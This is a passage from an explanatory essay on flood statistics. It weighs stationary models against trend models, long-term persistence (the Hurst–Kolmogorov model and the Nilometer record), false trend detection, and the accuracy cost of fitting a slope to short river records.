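Koutsoyiannis and Montanari also make the broader claim that nonstationarity "forbids inference from data". A process is ergodic if averages over a single, sufficiently long history approach the averages over all possible histories. Hydrologists have only one history of each river, so they rely on ergodicity whenever they use the average of a record to estimate the mean. If the mean depends on the date, there is no single mean for the average to approach, so a nonstationary process isn't ergodic.

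Serinaldi and colleagues apply the same argument to the whole distribution of floods. If the distribution changes every year, a histogram of 60 annual maxima doesn't describe the floods of any particular year.

They are right about the average and the histogram. But if no inference at all were possible, nobody could fit a straight line to a series that rises over time, and people do this successfully every day. Suppose that

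x(t) = a + bt + e(t)

where the error e(t) is stationary and ergodic with a mean of zero. The change from one year to the next is

x(t) − x(t − 1) = b + e(t) − e(t − 1)

which is stationary, with a mean of b. Averaging these changes over n years of data cancels all the errors except the last and the first:

[x(n) − x(1)] / (n − 1) = b + [e(n) − e(1)] / (n − 1)

As the record gets longer, the final term shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches b, so one history is enough to learn the slope. Ordinary trend regression uses the data more efficiently, but it also works because the errors are stationary, even though the series is not.

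Serinaldi and colleagues accept that inference is possible once a transformation such as differencing has produced a stationary process, provided that the analyst has assumed a specific form of nonstationarity. That is a much milder objection. The analyst has to assume, for example, that the trend is a straight line, and no record can prove that a line will continue, whether it is sloped or flat.

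Koutsoyiannis and Montanari make a similar repair. They consider a stationary process x(t) = a·u(t), in which the multiplier a is drawn at random once and then stays fixed. This process isn't ergodic, because a single history shows only one value of a. They argue that a physical system has only one history, so the analyst can treat that value as a constant. An analyst using a trend model can treat the slope the same way.

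The ergodicity argument holds only as a warning about short records. Under the formula above, the error in the slope shrinks to zero as the record gets longer, but it may still be far from zero in a 40-year flood record, especially if high and low years cluster.

### Change that nobody can predict

The fifth step matters most in practice, because most of the changes that worry engineers are hard to predict. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis argue that someone who knows that a river's statistics are changing, but doesn't know how, has to use a stationary model because they have no function to put into a nonstationary one.

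A stationary model can still use the latest flows to forecast the next few, a practice statisticians call conditioning. In Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's artificial series, for example, the best guess is the current local average for the near future and the long-run average for the distant future.

Between the two, the forecast moves gradually from one to the other. At step 100 the level is 3.5, and the chance that it will still be in force k steps later is about e^(−k/50). Otherwise the computer will have drawn a new level, which will be 2 on average. The forecast is therefore

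2 + 1.5·e^(−k/50)

This gives 3.2 for ten steps ahead, 2.6 for fifty and 2.1 for 150. The forecasts fall because the model assumes that high values eventually return to a long-run average. An analyst who had fitted a rising line to the first 100 values would forecast a further rise.

The calculation is easy for someone who knows the rule. An analyst with only the first 100 values, which average about 2.3 and contain a single jump, would know neither the long-run average nor the typical length of a regime. So the stationary forecast also depends on quantities that can't be estimated precisely from a short record, and an analyst who follows the advice to "use a stationary model" still has to estimate them.

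Nor is unpredictable change always stationary. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step:

Y(i) = Y(i − 1) + X(i)

If the steps have a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and the walk starts at zero, its mean is always zero and nobody can predict whether it will go up or down. But the variances of the steps add up, so the variance of Y(i) is iσ². Because this variance grows with time, the random walk is nonstationary.

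Koutsoyiannis had explained this well before the 2014 papers. Koutsoyiannis (2008), in *On detectability of nonstationarity from data using statistical tools*, classed random walks as nonstationary, but argued that real processes of this kind have bounds or losses that make them stationary. A particle drifting in a glass of water can't leave the glass. A reservoir adds up its inflows, as a random walk adds up its steps, but it also loses water through evaporation, leaks and spills. Its storage follows

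Y(i) = aY(i − 1) + X(i)

where a is slightly less than 1. With independent steps, the variance now levels off at σ²/(1 − a²), and the process is stationary after a transition period.

This is the premise that the fifth step needs. Unpredictable change calls for a stationary model if something pulls the process back. But it also matters how soon the pull takes effect. Starting from a known value and setting σ² to 1, the equation gives these variances:

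| a | Variance after 50 years | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random walk) | 50 | grows without limit |
| 0.999 | 48 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 32 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

With a = 0.95, the value Koutsoyiannis used, the process settles down well within the life of a bridge. With a = 0.999, it is still bounded in principle, but over 50 years it behaves almost exactly like a random walk. An engineer would need to know which case applied, but a few decades of records are hardly enough to distinguish 0.999 from 1.

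Bounds aren't sufficient for stationarity either. Floods on a river could rise for 80 years as the planet warmed and then level off. They would stay within limits throughout, but their distribution would depend on the date.

A different example answers the claim that someone who doesn't know the shape of a change can't set up a nonstationary model. Suppose that an engineer expects the average flood to drift steadily from now on but has no idea whether it will go up or down. The engineer can treat the slope as a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. If the ordinary scatter of the floods has a variance of σ², the variance t years from now is

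σ² + s²t²

This depends on t, so the model is nonstationary, though it contains no known trend. The engineer has specified only how uncertain the slope is.

The Moose River's record, for example, implies a standard deviation of roughly 750 cubic feet per second from year to year. Let s be 7.6 cubic feet per second per year, the slope of the line through the two halves of the record. After 50 years the standard deviation would be √(750² + 380²), or about 840, an increase of 12%. So Montanari and Koutsoyiannis are wrong that an unknown change has to lead to a stationary model, but on this river a stationary model with somewhat wider uncertainty would work nearly as well.

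Koutsoyiannis maintains that nonstationary models understate uncertainty, and that conventional stationary models do too because they leave out the slow swings. His advice is therefore both to drop the trend and to stop treating the years as independent, which widens the uncertainty.

### Humility and patience

Harry Lins and Timothy Cohn reached a similar conclusion in 2011 without relying on the definition of nonstationarity. They asked how engineers could match their designs to nature if nobody understands how rivers behave over the long term. They pointed to slow natural swings, the difficulties these cause for statistical tests, and the way conclusions about a river depend on arbitrary choices of sample. They wrote that in such circumstances "humility may be more important than physics".

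This is a better argument for simple models than the claim that trends are illegitimate. It makes the choice of model depend on how much people know, so the best choice can differ between rivers and change as knowledge improves. But being humble about what we know doesn't always mean choosing the stationary model. If floods are increasing, that model will underestimate them. Its flaws are well understood only in the sense that everyone knows what it leaves out, and the engineer still won't know how large the underestimate is.

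Matalas was more concerned with how long a trend can last. He doubted that one could continue far into the future "without catastrophic consequences", and remarked that, however long an apparent trend has lasted, one can never be sure it is a trend unless the series ends. He also thought water systems had enough spare capacity and flexibility to cope with a good deal of change, at least for a while, even if their designers had assumed stationarity. Milly and his co-authors had suggested that hydrology might need an effort as concentrated as the Harvard Water Program, which brought engineers and economists together in the late 1950s. Matalas thought ordinary research grants would be enough. In his view, hydrologists had not yet exhausted the usefulness of assuming stationarity in a changing climate.

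He conceded that the old conditions might never return, and that rivers might settle into a stationary state around a different average. But a model with one average before the change and another after it is nonstationary. The transition could take decades, and a dam built at its start would have to withstand the floods in the meantime.

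## Whether slow natural swings can explain the trends

A flood record of 40 or 70 years may cover only the rising part of a slow natural swing. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari think such swings can account for many apparent trends, whereas Milly and colleagues expect warming to cause an additional change. Data could in principle settle this disagreement, because it is about how rivers behave.

### Hurst's reservoir and the Nilometer

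Harold Edwin Hurst, a British hydrologist who worked on the Nile for more than 60 years, wanted to know how large a reservoir Egypt would need to release the same amount of water every year. Klemeš (1976) describes the method in *Geophysical Time Series and Catastrophism*. Hurst subtracted the long-run average from each year's flow and kept a running total of the differences. The total rises in wet periods and falls in dry ones, and the gap between its highest and lowest points, R, is the storage the reservoir needs. Dividing R by the standard deviation of the annual flows, S, makes different rivers comparable.

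If the years are independent, R/S averages about √(πn/2) over a long record of n years. In 1951 Hurst published results for 690 series, including river levels, rainfall, temperatures and tree rings, in which R/S grew faster, roughly as (n/2)^0.72. At that rate, the reservoir must hold 16.7 standard deviations of annual flow instead of 12.5 over 100 years, and 88 instead of 40 over 1,000 years.

Graves, Gramacy and colleagues (2014) warn in *A brief history of long memory* that the figure of 0.72 is less reliable than it looks, because Hurst drew every line through the same fixed starting point, which pulled the estimates towards the middle. But Benoît Mandelbrot and James Wallis repeated the analysis in 1969 with a better method and found the same general pattern.

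The most famous example is the record from the Roda Nilometer, a water gauge in Cairo. *LTP*, a 2013 essay by Koutsoyiannis, uses its 849 annual minimum levels from 622 to 1470, which have a mean of 2.74 metres and a standard deviation of 1.00 metre. If the years were independent, 30-year averages would have a standard deviation of only 0.18 metres. But they swing widely, with a low around 780 and highs around 1110 and 1440. Levels had been falling for about a century before the low, and they rose afterwards. Anyone who fitted a line to the record in 780 would have found a convincing downward trend, long before industry could have caused one.

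### The Hurst–Kolmogorov model

Kolmogorov had published a mathematical process with this behaviour in 1940. Koutsoyiannis calls it the Hurst–Kolmogorov model. It is stationary, and besides a mean and a standard deviation σ it has one more parameter, the Hurst coefficient H. The variance of an average over n consecutive years is

σ² / n^(2 − 2H)

With H = 0.5, the variance of the n-year mean is σ²/n, the usual result for independent years. As H approaches 1, averaging over more years reduces the variance less.

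The formula also determines how closely one year resembles the next. If two successive years have a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Setting this equal to σ²/2^(2 − 2H) gives

ρ = 2^(2H − 1) − 1

For H = 0.8, the correlation ρ between neighbouring years is 0.52. The averages of neighbouring decades or centuries have the same correlation, because the model has the same statistical structure at every time scale. The correlation between single years falls slowly as they get further apart, to about 0.19 after ten years and 0.10 after fifty. Hydrologists call this slow decay long-term persistence. In a simpler model, where each year depends directly only on the one before, a correlation of 0.52 between neighbouring years would fall to about 0.001 after ten years.

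Persistence means that a long record contains less information about the mean than its length suggests. The average of n′ independent years has a variance of σ²/n′. Setting this equal to the variance above gives the effective sample size, the number of independent years that would fix the mean equally well:

n′ = n^(2 − 2H)

With H = 0.8, a century of data counts as 100^0.4, or about 6.3 independent years. Koutsoyiannis estimates H at 0.87 for the Nilometer, so its 849 years count as 849^0.26, or about 5.8. The standard error of the record's mean is 0.42 metres, rather than the 0.03 metres it would be if the years were independent.

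| H | 40 years count as | 100 years count as | 849 years count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 100 | 849 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 40 | 220 |
| 0.7 | 9.1 | 16 | 57 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Collecting more data reduces the error in the mean only slowly when H is high. Halving the error requires a record four times as long if the years are independent, but 32 times as long if H = 0.8.

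The effective sample size applies only to the mean. A hundred years of persistent data still contain plenty of information about year-to-year variation. But they understate the total variation, because the average of the record moves with the slow swings. Koutsoyiannis calculates that with H = 0.9 and 100 years of data, the usual estimate of the standard deviation is 22% too low.

Persistence also makes apparent trends more common. With H = 0.8, a gap as large as the one between the two halves of the Moose River's record would occur by chance about half the time, compared with nearly one time in five without persistence.

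### How often ordinary tests give false trends

Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, measured how badly persistence can mislead an analyst. They generated artificial series with no trend, using every combination of seven lengths (100 to 2,000 data points) and five values of H (0.5 to 0.9). They then applied four trend tests, each supposed to find a false trend 5% of the time.

The ordinary test, which fits a straight line and treats the years as independent, found false trends about half the time when H was around 0.85. Longer records did not fix this. A test that allowed each year to depend on the previous one still had a false alarm rate of about 25% at H = 0.9. A test that allowed for long-term persistence had a rate of almost 15% in some cases, and only an adjusted version of it stayed near 5%.

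The rates are so high because the fitted slope varies much more than the ordinary test assumes. With 100 years and H = 0.85, the slope's standard deviation is about 2.5 times as large as it would be if the years were independent. This range of H is plausible for rivers. Cohn and Lins cite a 1998 study of American streamflow by Richard Vogel and colleagues, in which the middle half of the estimates of H ran from about 0.8 to 0.9. But those estimates assumed that all the correlation between years came from long-term persistence, and the records were so short that short-term dependence could explain them equally well.

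Cohn and Lins then tested the warming of the Northern Hemisphere from 1856 to 2002. Every version of the model gave nearly the same slope, between 0.0045 and 0.0053 °C a year, or roughly 0.7 °C over the whole period. The p-value, the chance of a slope at least this large if there is no trend, depended enormously on the assumed persistence:

| Assumption about the years | p-value |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
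| Each depends on the previous one | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Long-term persistence (adjusted test) | 0.009 |
| Long-term persistence and short-term dependence | 0.07 |

Cohn and Lins stressed the last figure, which is above the usual 5% threshold. They accepted that the planet had warmed but thought natural dynamics might be responsible. Their evidence for this is weaker than the loss of 25 orders of magnitude suggests. The warming was still significant at the 1% level under the adjusted test, the only one that had performed well in their simulations. And a p-value of 7% doesn't mean that the warming has a 7% chance of being natural, or that natural causes are a better explanation.

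Their simulations are more convincing as a warning about the ordinary test. They also recommend the adjusted test because it detects real trends almost as well as the ordinary one when the years are independent. When the years are persistent, however, any test that keeps to its stated rate of false alarms misses more trends. With H = 0.8, even a test that used the correct H would miss the steady growth assumed earlier for the Moose River nearly four times in five, compared with about half the time if the years were independent. So persistence weakens the evidence for a trend and also makes it harder to rule one out.

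### Benestad's reply and Koutsoyiannis's answer

Eight days after the paper appeared, the climate scientist Rasmus Benestad replied in RealClimate's *Naturally trendy?* (2005) that Cohn and Lins "pitch statistics against physics". A planet can't warm without a source of energy, and their statistical models contain no energy budget. Benestad proposed using long runs of climate models without human influence to measure how far temperature drifts by itself. He wrote that no such model produced the observed warming without added greenhouse gases.

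He also suspected circular reasoning. If greenhouse gases have pushed temperatures up, the rise makes neighbouring decades look more alike, which increases the estimate of H. The analyst then uses that H to conclude that the rise could be natural.

This effect can be large. Suppose that 100 yearly values are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a real trend raises them by 2 over the century. The trend adds 2²/12, or about 0.33, to the variance of single years, which rises from 1 to about 1.33. It adds nearly as much to the variance of ten-year averages, which rises from 0.10 to about 0.43. An analyst who compared the two variances without knowing about the trend would estimate H at about 0.75, though the correct value is 0.5.

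Cohn and Lins had partly guarded against this by estimating the trend and the persistence together, but they modeled the trend as a straight line. If the effect of greenhouse gases and other influences rose unevenly, the uneven part would remain in the residuals and still look like persistence.

Koutsoyiannis (2005), in *Two comments on “Naturally trendy?” by Rasmus E. Benestad on Real Climate*, answered that the question of how much of a trend is natural is statistical, and that using a method suited to persistent data is simply correct statistics. For anyone worried about circularity, he recommended a technique from the climate scientist Hans von Storch, which splits the record in two and estimates natural variability from the first part only. He also pointed to the Nilometer record, whose medieval swings can't be due to industrial emissions. He denied that a probabilistic model rules out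 physical causes, since a die obeys the laws of mechanics but people still use probabilities to predict how it will land.

Splitting the record removes the circularity, but half a record is even less suitable for estimating H. The Nilometer is better evidence for rivers. It shows that a large river can have century-long swings without human influence, but not that global temperature can. Benestad's energy argument applies to global temperature but not to a single river, because the planet as a whole needs extra energy to warm, while one river can have a wet century if storms shift from one region to another. Natural persistence is therefore a more plausible alternative to a trend for floods than for global temperature.

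In his 2013 essay, Koutsoyiannis returned to temperature with a longer record and a persistent model with H = 0.94. Under this model, he put the chance that 11 of the warmest years in the 162-year record would fall within some 12-year period at 0.1%. If the years were independent, the wait for such a cluster would be about 100,000 times the age of the universe. He distrusted this kind of calculation because people had noticed the run of warm years before choosing the test, so he preferred to compare 30-year averages at various distances apart. At 90 years apart, a few of the latest differences exceeded the 1% threshold, which he called "perhaps" significant because he had ignored the uncertainty in H. At 120 years apart, none did. So even by a critic's method, it had become hard, though not impossible, to explain the warming by persistence alone.

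### Athens plans for a long drought

The persistent model made a practical difference in Athens. The flow of the Boeoticos Kephisos, one of the rivers that supply the city, had been declining for most of the twentieth century when a seven-year drought began in 1988. During the drought, its average flow was 44% of the earlier average. Koutsoyiannis uses the drought to compare three ways of planning.

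If the years are independent, the driest ten-year period on record has a return period of about 100,000 years. Under the Hurst–Kolmogorov model with H = 0.79, the return period is 270 years, mostly because ten-year averages vary more. If σ is the standard deviation of annual values, the standard deviation of ten-year averages is σ/√10, or 0.32σ, with independent years and σ/10^0.21, or 0.62σ, with H = 0.79. The drought was about 3.7 standard deviations below the mean in the first case. In the second, it was only about 1.8 below, after a further correction because short records underestimate σ.

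The future also looks much less certain under the persistent model. For the average flow over 30 years, the range between the 95% limits is about 200% of the mean, compared with about 50% if flows are assumed to be independent. Koutsoyiannis reports that Athens plans for the wider range.

A straight line through the declining flows would have the river dry up by 2050. It would also reduce the standard deviation from 70 to 55 millimetres of runoff, because part of the variation would be attributed to the trend. Koutsoyiannis calls both results absurd. Six climate-model projections had the opposite fault. They stayed close to each other and to the latest 30-year average, even though the models had failed to reproduce most of the past decline.

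This is a good argument against extending the trend line but a weaker one for the persistent model. Koutsoyiannis estimated H from a record that included both the decline and the drought, so it is no surprise that they look ordinary under the model. He also mentions that people had been taking more water from the basin in recent years, so the decline may not have been entirely natural. Even so, the wider range is probably the safer basis for planning, because a city that prepares for decades of low flow can cope whether the cause is a natural swing or a lasting change.

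Floods are a harder case because an annual maximum may depend on a single storm. Koutsoyiannis cites a finding by Günter Blöschl and Montanari that five of the six largest nineteenth-century floods on the Danube at Vienna came in the century's last two decades. This is only modest evidence of persistence. If floods were equally likely in every year, the chance of at least five falling in those two decades would be about 1 in 600, but nobody chose those decades in advance. The chance of five of the six falling within some 20-year period would be about 3%, and there are many rivers in which to look for such a cluster.

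### One record, two explanations

In a 1974 paper, the hydrologist Vít Klemeš showed that Hurst's pattern doesn't require long memory. Suppose a river's mean flow stays constant for some years, jumps to a new level, stays there for another period, and so on. If short periods are common and long ones rare, R/S grows as Hurst found. But if the analyst measures each year's departure from the mean of its own period, the extra growth disappears and the exponent returns to 0.5.

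Klemeš thought jumps in the mean were physically more believable than infinite memory. The outflow from a lake depends on its level today, however the water got there, and it is hard to imagine how the temperature in May 1850 could directly affect this month's. He concluded that Hurst's pattern might come from assuming a constant mean when the mean had changed.

Koutsoyiannis also rejects the idea of literal memory and cites Klemeš in support, but he counts a process with random jumps, like his artificial series, as stationary. According to Klemeš, almost any series can be seen either as large fluctuations around a constant mean or as small fluctuations around a mean that changes sharply.

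A real trend can also produce Hurst's pattern. Graves and colleagues describe a 1983 proof by Bhattacharya and co-authors that a process with only short memory shows the pattern if a suitable, steadily rising or falling trend is added to it. So we can't use a high estimate of H as evidence against a trend, or a significant trend as evidence against persistence.

On the Moose River, another 34 years of floods might not be enough to distinguish a trend from slow natural swings. If H is 0.8 and we use only the averages of the record's two halves, the best forecast for the average of the next 34 annual floods is about 2,290 cubic feet per second, with a standard error of 340. Extending a line through the two averages and treating years as independent gives 2,640, with a standard error of about 320. The forecasts are only about one standard error apart, so even if one turned out to be exactly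 right in 2048, an analyst with 102 years of floods would still have little reason to reject the other model.

### Estimating H from a short record

Adding persistence to a stationary GEV requires one extra parameter, H, just as adding a straight-line trend requires one, the slope. Critics who object to estimating a slope from 40 years of data have to estimate H from the same 40 years or take it from longer records elsewhere.

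Forty years are far too few. In *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026), researchers simulated 1,000 series for each combination of settings and tried to recover the values of H they had used. When H was constant, the typical error was about 0.03 with 1,000 observations and 0.04 to 0.05 with 500. They concluded that 200 observations did not contain enough information for accurate estimates, which tended to be too low. (Their method also allowed H to change over time, which makes the task harder.)

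Small errors in H greatly change the estimated effective size of a record. If the correct value of H is 0.8, a 100-year record has an effective size of 6.3, but an error of 0.05 could make it appear to be 4 or 10, and an error of 0.1 could make it appear as low as 2.5 or as high as 16. Koutsoyiannis acknowledges that H is uncertain and adds that a short record may hide persistence altogether. That is true, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a supporter can cite a high estimate as evidence of persistence and attribute a low one to the shortness of the record.

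### Recent attempts to tell them apart

Statisticians are still working on how to tell long memory from nonstationarity. Ould Haye and Philippe (2025), in *A Frequency-Domain NonStationarity Test for dependent data*, explain that the two are hard to distinguish because in both cases the correlations in the data fade slowly. When H was 0.95, an older test designed to allow for long memory wrongly rejected stationarity 15–20% of the time instead of the intended 5%, even with 1,000 or 4,000 observations.

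Their new test compares the slow fluctuations in the whole series with those in short blocks of it. It treats the process as nonstationary unless the data show otherwise, whereas Koutsoyiannis and Montanari want stationarity to be the default. In simulations, its error rate stayed close to 5%, but those simulations used 2,000 observations, and "nonstationary" meant a process similar to a random walk. The test wasn't designed to distinguish persistence from a fixed trend, which is what the hydrologists disagree about.

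*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) addresses a problem closer to Klemeš's, though its data are for electricity demand. Analysts often look for sudden changes in the mean by adding breaks to a model as long as the better fit outweighs a penalty for complexity. Nikseresht proves that if the data have long memory and the analyst ignores it, the chance of choosing breaks that don't exist approaches 100% as the record grows. Real shifts in the mean also make data with short memory look persistent.

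Nikseresht addresses this by estimating breaks and memory together. The procedure first finds the best set of breaks on the assumption that there is no memory. It then estimates the memory that remains, filters it out of the data, and looks for breaks again, repeating these steps until the results stop changing. This is fairer than assuming either explanation, and hydrologists could try it on floods. But Nikseresht had about 5,000 daily values from fourteen years in New England, while a record of a river's annual maximums has only one value per year.

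## What an added trend costs in accuracy

An engineer who can't tell a trend from a slow fluctuation still has to estimate the floods of 2050. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis say that the choice of model should depend on bias and variance, but they don't calculate when adding a trend makes the estimate more accurate. The calculation is short if the trend is a straight line and each year's flood is independent of the others.

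### The break-even slope

Suppose a record has n annual maxima that scatter independently, with standard deviation σ, around a mean that changes by b each year. We want to estimate the mean d years after the middle of the record, which is the mean at the middle plus bd.

A stationary model uses the average of the record. This leaves out the change, so its squared bias is b²d², and its variance is σ²/n. Together they make up the mean squared error:

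constant mean: σ²/n + b²d²

A trend model fits a line by least squares and extends it. If the true change is a straight line, the estimate has no bias, but the fitted slope has a variance of σ²/S, where S is the sum of the squared distances of the years from the middle:

S = n(n² − 1)/12

An error in the slope grows in proportion to d. The errors in the average and in the slope are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

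fitted line: σ²/n + σ²d²/S

The first term is the same in both expressions, and d² cancels from the second. The line is therefore more accurate only if

|b| > σ/√S

The right-hand side is the standard error of the slope, which is the standard deviation of the estimated slope over many records of the same length. So adding a trend improves accuracy only if the true slope is larger than this standard error, no matter how far ahead the engineer is predicting.

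With 30 years of data, S is 2,247.5 and the break-even slope is about 0.021σ a year, or 0.63σ over the 30 years. Thirty years after the middle of the record, the variance of the predicted mean is 0.43σ² with a fitted trend and 0.033σ² without one, a ratio of 13. S grows with the cube of n, so 60 years of data lower the break-even slope to 0.0075σ a year.

The horizon doesn't affect which estimate is better, but it does affect how much is at stake. For a 30-year record, the typical errors (the square roots of the mean squared errors, in units of σ) are:

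| Year to estimate | Fitted line | Constant mean, no slope | Constant mean, slope 0.01σ | Constant mean, slope 0.04σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the record | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 15 years later | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1.19 |
| 50 years later | 1.37 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 2.59 |

Fifty years after the end of the record, the fitted line's error is larger than the floods' year-to-year scatter, even though the model is correct.

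### A mean of recent years

Vogel and Kroll (2020), in *A comparison of estimators of the conditional mean under non-stationary conditions*, worked out the same trade-off for estimating the mean flood in the latest year of a record. They assume that the engineer already knows of a physical cause for the trend, such as a growing city. If there is in fact no trend, the fitted line's mean squared error is three to four times that of the plain average. The two are equally accurate when the trend's one-sided p-value is about 17%, which corresponds to a slope of one standard error.

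This result partly supports using trends. Analysts commonly drop a trend if its p-value is above 5% or 10%, but Vogel and Kroll point out that some of the dropped trends would have been more accurate than the plain average.

Vogel and Kroll also tested the average of only the most recent years, which has less bias than the full average and doesn't require estimating a slope. At the break-even slope for a 30-year record, the trend line and the full average both have a mean squared error of 0.127σ² in the final year, compared with 0.087σ² for the average of the last 17 years. They found that the trend line beats the best recent average only when the slope's p-value is below about 5%.

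Choosing how many years to average requires some idea of the slope, though in simulations an estimated slope did nearly as well as the true one. The recent average is also an estimate for today, so it doesn't account for later changes that could affect a bridge that has to last until 2075.

### The engineer sees only the estimated slope

The break-even rule depends on the true slope, which nobody knows. On the Moose River, with 68 years of data and a standard deviation of about 750 cubic feet per second, the break-even slope is 4.6 cubic feet per second a year. The line through the averages of the two halves of the record rises by 7.6 a year. If that were the true slope, adding a trend would improve accuracy. But the record is compatible with no slope and with twice that slope. Even when there is no trend, the estimated slope is larger than its standard error in about a third of records.

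A significance test doesn't solve this. If the true slope is exactly at the break-even point, roughly one record in six will pass a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the estimated slope in those records will average about 2.5 times the true one, because only exaggerated estimates pass. At this slope, an engineer who lets the test decide whether to fit a line will have about a quarter more mean squared error from the slope than one who always fits a line or one who never does.

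The engineer can also use part of the slope. Multiplying the estimate by a number k between 0 and 1 leaves some bias but reduces the variance, and the best value is

k = b² / (b² + σ²/S)

At the break-even point, k is one half, and using half the fitted slope halves the error due to the slope. Choosing k again requires a guess about b. Bayesian methods state the guess as a prior, a probability distribution the analyst gives the parameters before looking at the record. *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates* (2020) found that bell-shaped priors gave narrower intervals for flood levels than priors that treated all values in a range as equally likely. An interval can therefore be narrow because of what the analyst assumed.

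The variance in these formulas comes from estimating the slope from the river's own record. If the slope comes from somewhere else, such as a climate projection, the constant mean is still wrong by bd, and the projection is wrong by d times the error in its slope. So a projected slope reduces the bias if and only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true slope. This condition is loose, which supports the claim by Milly and colleagues that a poor model of a process can be better than none. But for floods on a single river the sign is often uncertain, and a projection with the wrong sign increases the bias.

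### Persistence raises the threshold

Vogel and Kroll assumed independent years. With persistence, the trend still pays only if the true slope exceeds its standard error, but the standard error is larger. Under the Hurst–Kolmogorov model, persistence multiplies the variance of the fitted slope by approximately

3 · (1 − H)/(1 + H) · n^(2H − 1)

This equals 1 when H = 0.5. For 30 years and H = 0.8 it is 2.6, so the break-even slope rises by a factor of 1.6, to 0.034σ a year. Longer records also help less:

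| Years of record | Break-even rise over the record, independent years | Break-even rise, H = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63σ | 1.01σ |
| 68 | 0.42σ | 0.86σ |
| 100 | 0.35σ | 0.80σ |

On the Moose River, H = 0.8 would raise the break-even slope from 4.6 to 9.5 cubic feet per second a year, above the recorded slope of 7.6. Whether adding the trend improves accuracy therefore depends on H, and the 68-year record is too short to estimate H.

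Persistence also makes the constant mean less accurate, because it reduces the effective sample size of a short record. With H = 0.8, the variance of the predicted mean 30 years from the middle of the record is 1.28σ² with a trend line and 0.26σ² with a constant mean. When there is no trend, persistence reduces the constant mean's advantage from a factor of 13 to a factor of 5, because neither model estimates the average well.

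### From the mean to the 100-year flood

Engineers design for rare floods, and estimates of these also have errors from the scale and shape of the distribution. In *Effect of trends on the estimation of extreme precipitation quantiles*, Cancelliere, Bonaccorso and Rossi (2010) simulated annual rainfall maxima from a Gumbel distribution, which is a GEV with a shape parameter of zero. The mean fell by 0.02 standard deviations a year, and they estimated the 99% quantile, the 100-year value, for the year after the record ended. Removing a fitted trend always eliminated the bias, but it increased the overall error when the record was shorter than 30 years. The break-even formula for the mean gives 31 years for the same slope, so it seems to be a good guide to extremes as well, at least when the trend affects only the mean.

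They also found that when an analyst ignores a real trend, the error first falls as the record gets longer, then rises as older, less relevant years pull the estimate away from current conditions.

Yu, Cohn and Stedinger (2015), in *Estimating Non-stationary Flood Risk in a Changing Climate*, ran a similar comparison with the log-Pearson Type III distribution, projecting the 100-year flood 25 and 50 years ahead. The best method was to use the true slope, which an engineer is unlikely to know. They recommended fitting a slope over the standard stationary method only for trends of at least 0.5% a year. The apparent growth on the Moose River, about 0.3% a year, is below that threshold. But the stationary method was often inaccurate too, as were using only the last 30 years of data and adding a 25% safety factor.

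Griffin, Vesuviano and Stewart (2019), in *Have trends changed over time?*, refitted models to British peak flows as the records grew. The parameters of the stationary models tended to stabilise, whereas a single new value could greatly change those of the nonstationary models. In a least-squares fit, if the 31st flood in a record is three standard deviations (3σ) above what the model predicted, it raises a constant mean by about 0.1σ. It raises a linear trend's prediction for 30 years later by about 0.9σ, because points at the end of a line affect its slope most.

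### Intervals around a rare flood

In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) re-examined published trend models, this time reporting their uncertainty in full. They took three examples: Little Sugar Creek in Charlotte, North Carolina; the Red River of the North, on the border of North Dakota and Minnesota; and Assunpink Creek in Trenton, New Jersey. They added confidence intervals to the point estimates and examined how much the results depended on the analyst's choice of model.

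There are several ways to calculate such intervals. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Design Floods under Nonstationary Conditions* compares three of them on Assunpink Creek, using a GEV with changing parameters:

- The delta method works out how strongly the flood estimate responds to a small change in each parameter, and combines this with the parameters' variances and covariances. It is quick, but the interval is symmetric.
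- The bootstrap creates many artificial records, refits the model to each, and takes the range that contains, say, 95% of the resulting estimates.
- The profile likelihood method fixes the design flood at a trial value and fits the other parameters as well as it can. The interval consists of all the trial values that leave the data reasonably probable. It takes the most computing but is more accurate, and the interval can stretch further upwards than downwards, as it should for a rare flood.

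The delta method is simple enough to do by hand for a normal distribution. The 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the variance of its estimate includes the errors in both the estimated mean and the estimated standard deviation. With 30 years of data, the 95% interval for the 100-year flood 15 years after the record ends is about 1.4σ wide with a constant mean and 2.9σ with a fitted line. The line doubles the width of this interval, whereas it made the interval for the mean alone 3.6 times as wide. The factor is smaller here because the estimate of the 100-year flood is so uncertain even without a trend.

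Adding a trend also makes the estimate of the Moose River's 100-year flood less precise, but most of the uncertainty is there without it. In Bulletin 17C, the upper confidence limit on that flood is 1.9 times the lower one. If the analyst fits a linear trend to the logarithms of the annual peak flows and extends it to 2050, the ratio rises to roughly 2.3, assuming that each year's flood is independent of the others.

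Serinaldi and Kilsby concluded that fitting a trend model only to the record may not make the results more credible or accurate in practice, because the choice of model is uncertain. A poorly chosen model can easily give physically inconsistent results. Like Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, they accept a trend only if a well-defined mechanism explains it, and otherwise recommend a stationary model that allows for persistence.

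A stationary model can also look unstable when fitted to short records. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) fitted one to overlapping 30-year blocks of sea levels at Delfzijl in the Netherlands. Its estimates of the 100-year level ranged from 412 to 490 centimetres across 11 blocks, and the paper treats this as a reason to consider nonstationary models. But the 90% intervals were 146 to 285 centimetres wide. Even the narrowest was wider than the 78-centimetre range of the estimates, so the differences between blocks are weak evidence of a lasting change.

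### What information criteria correct for

Hydrologists often choose between models with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The best known is Akaike's, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

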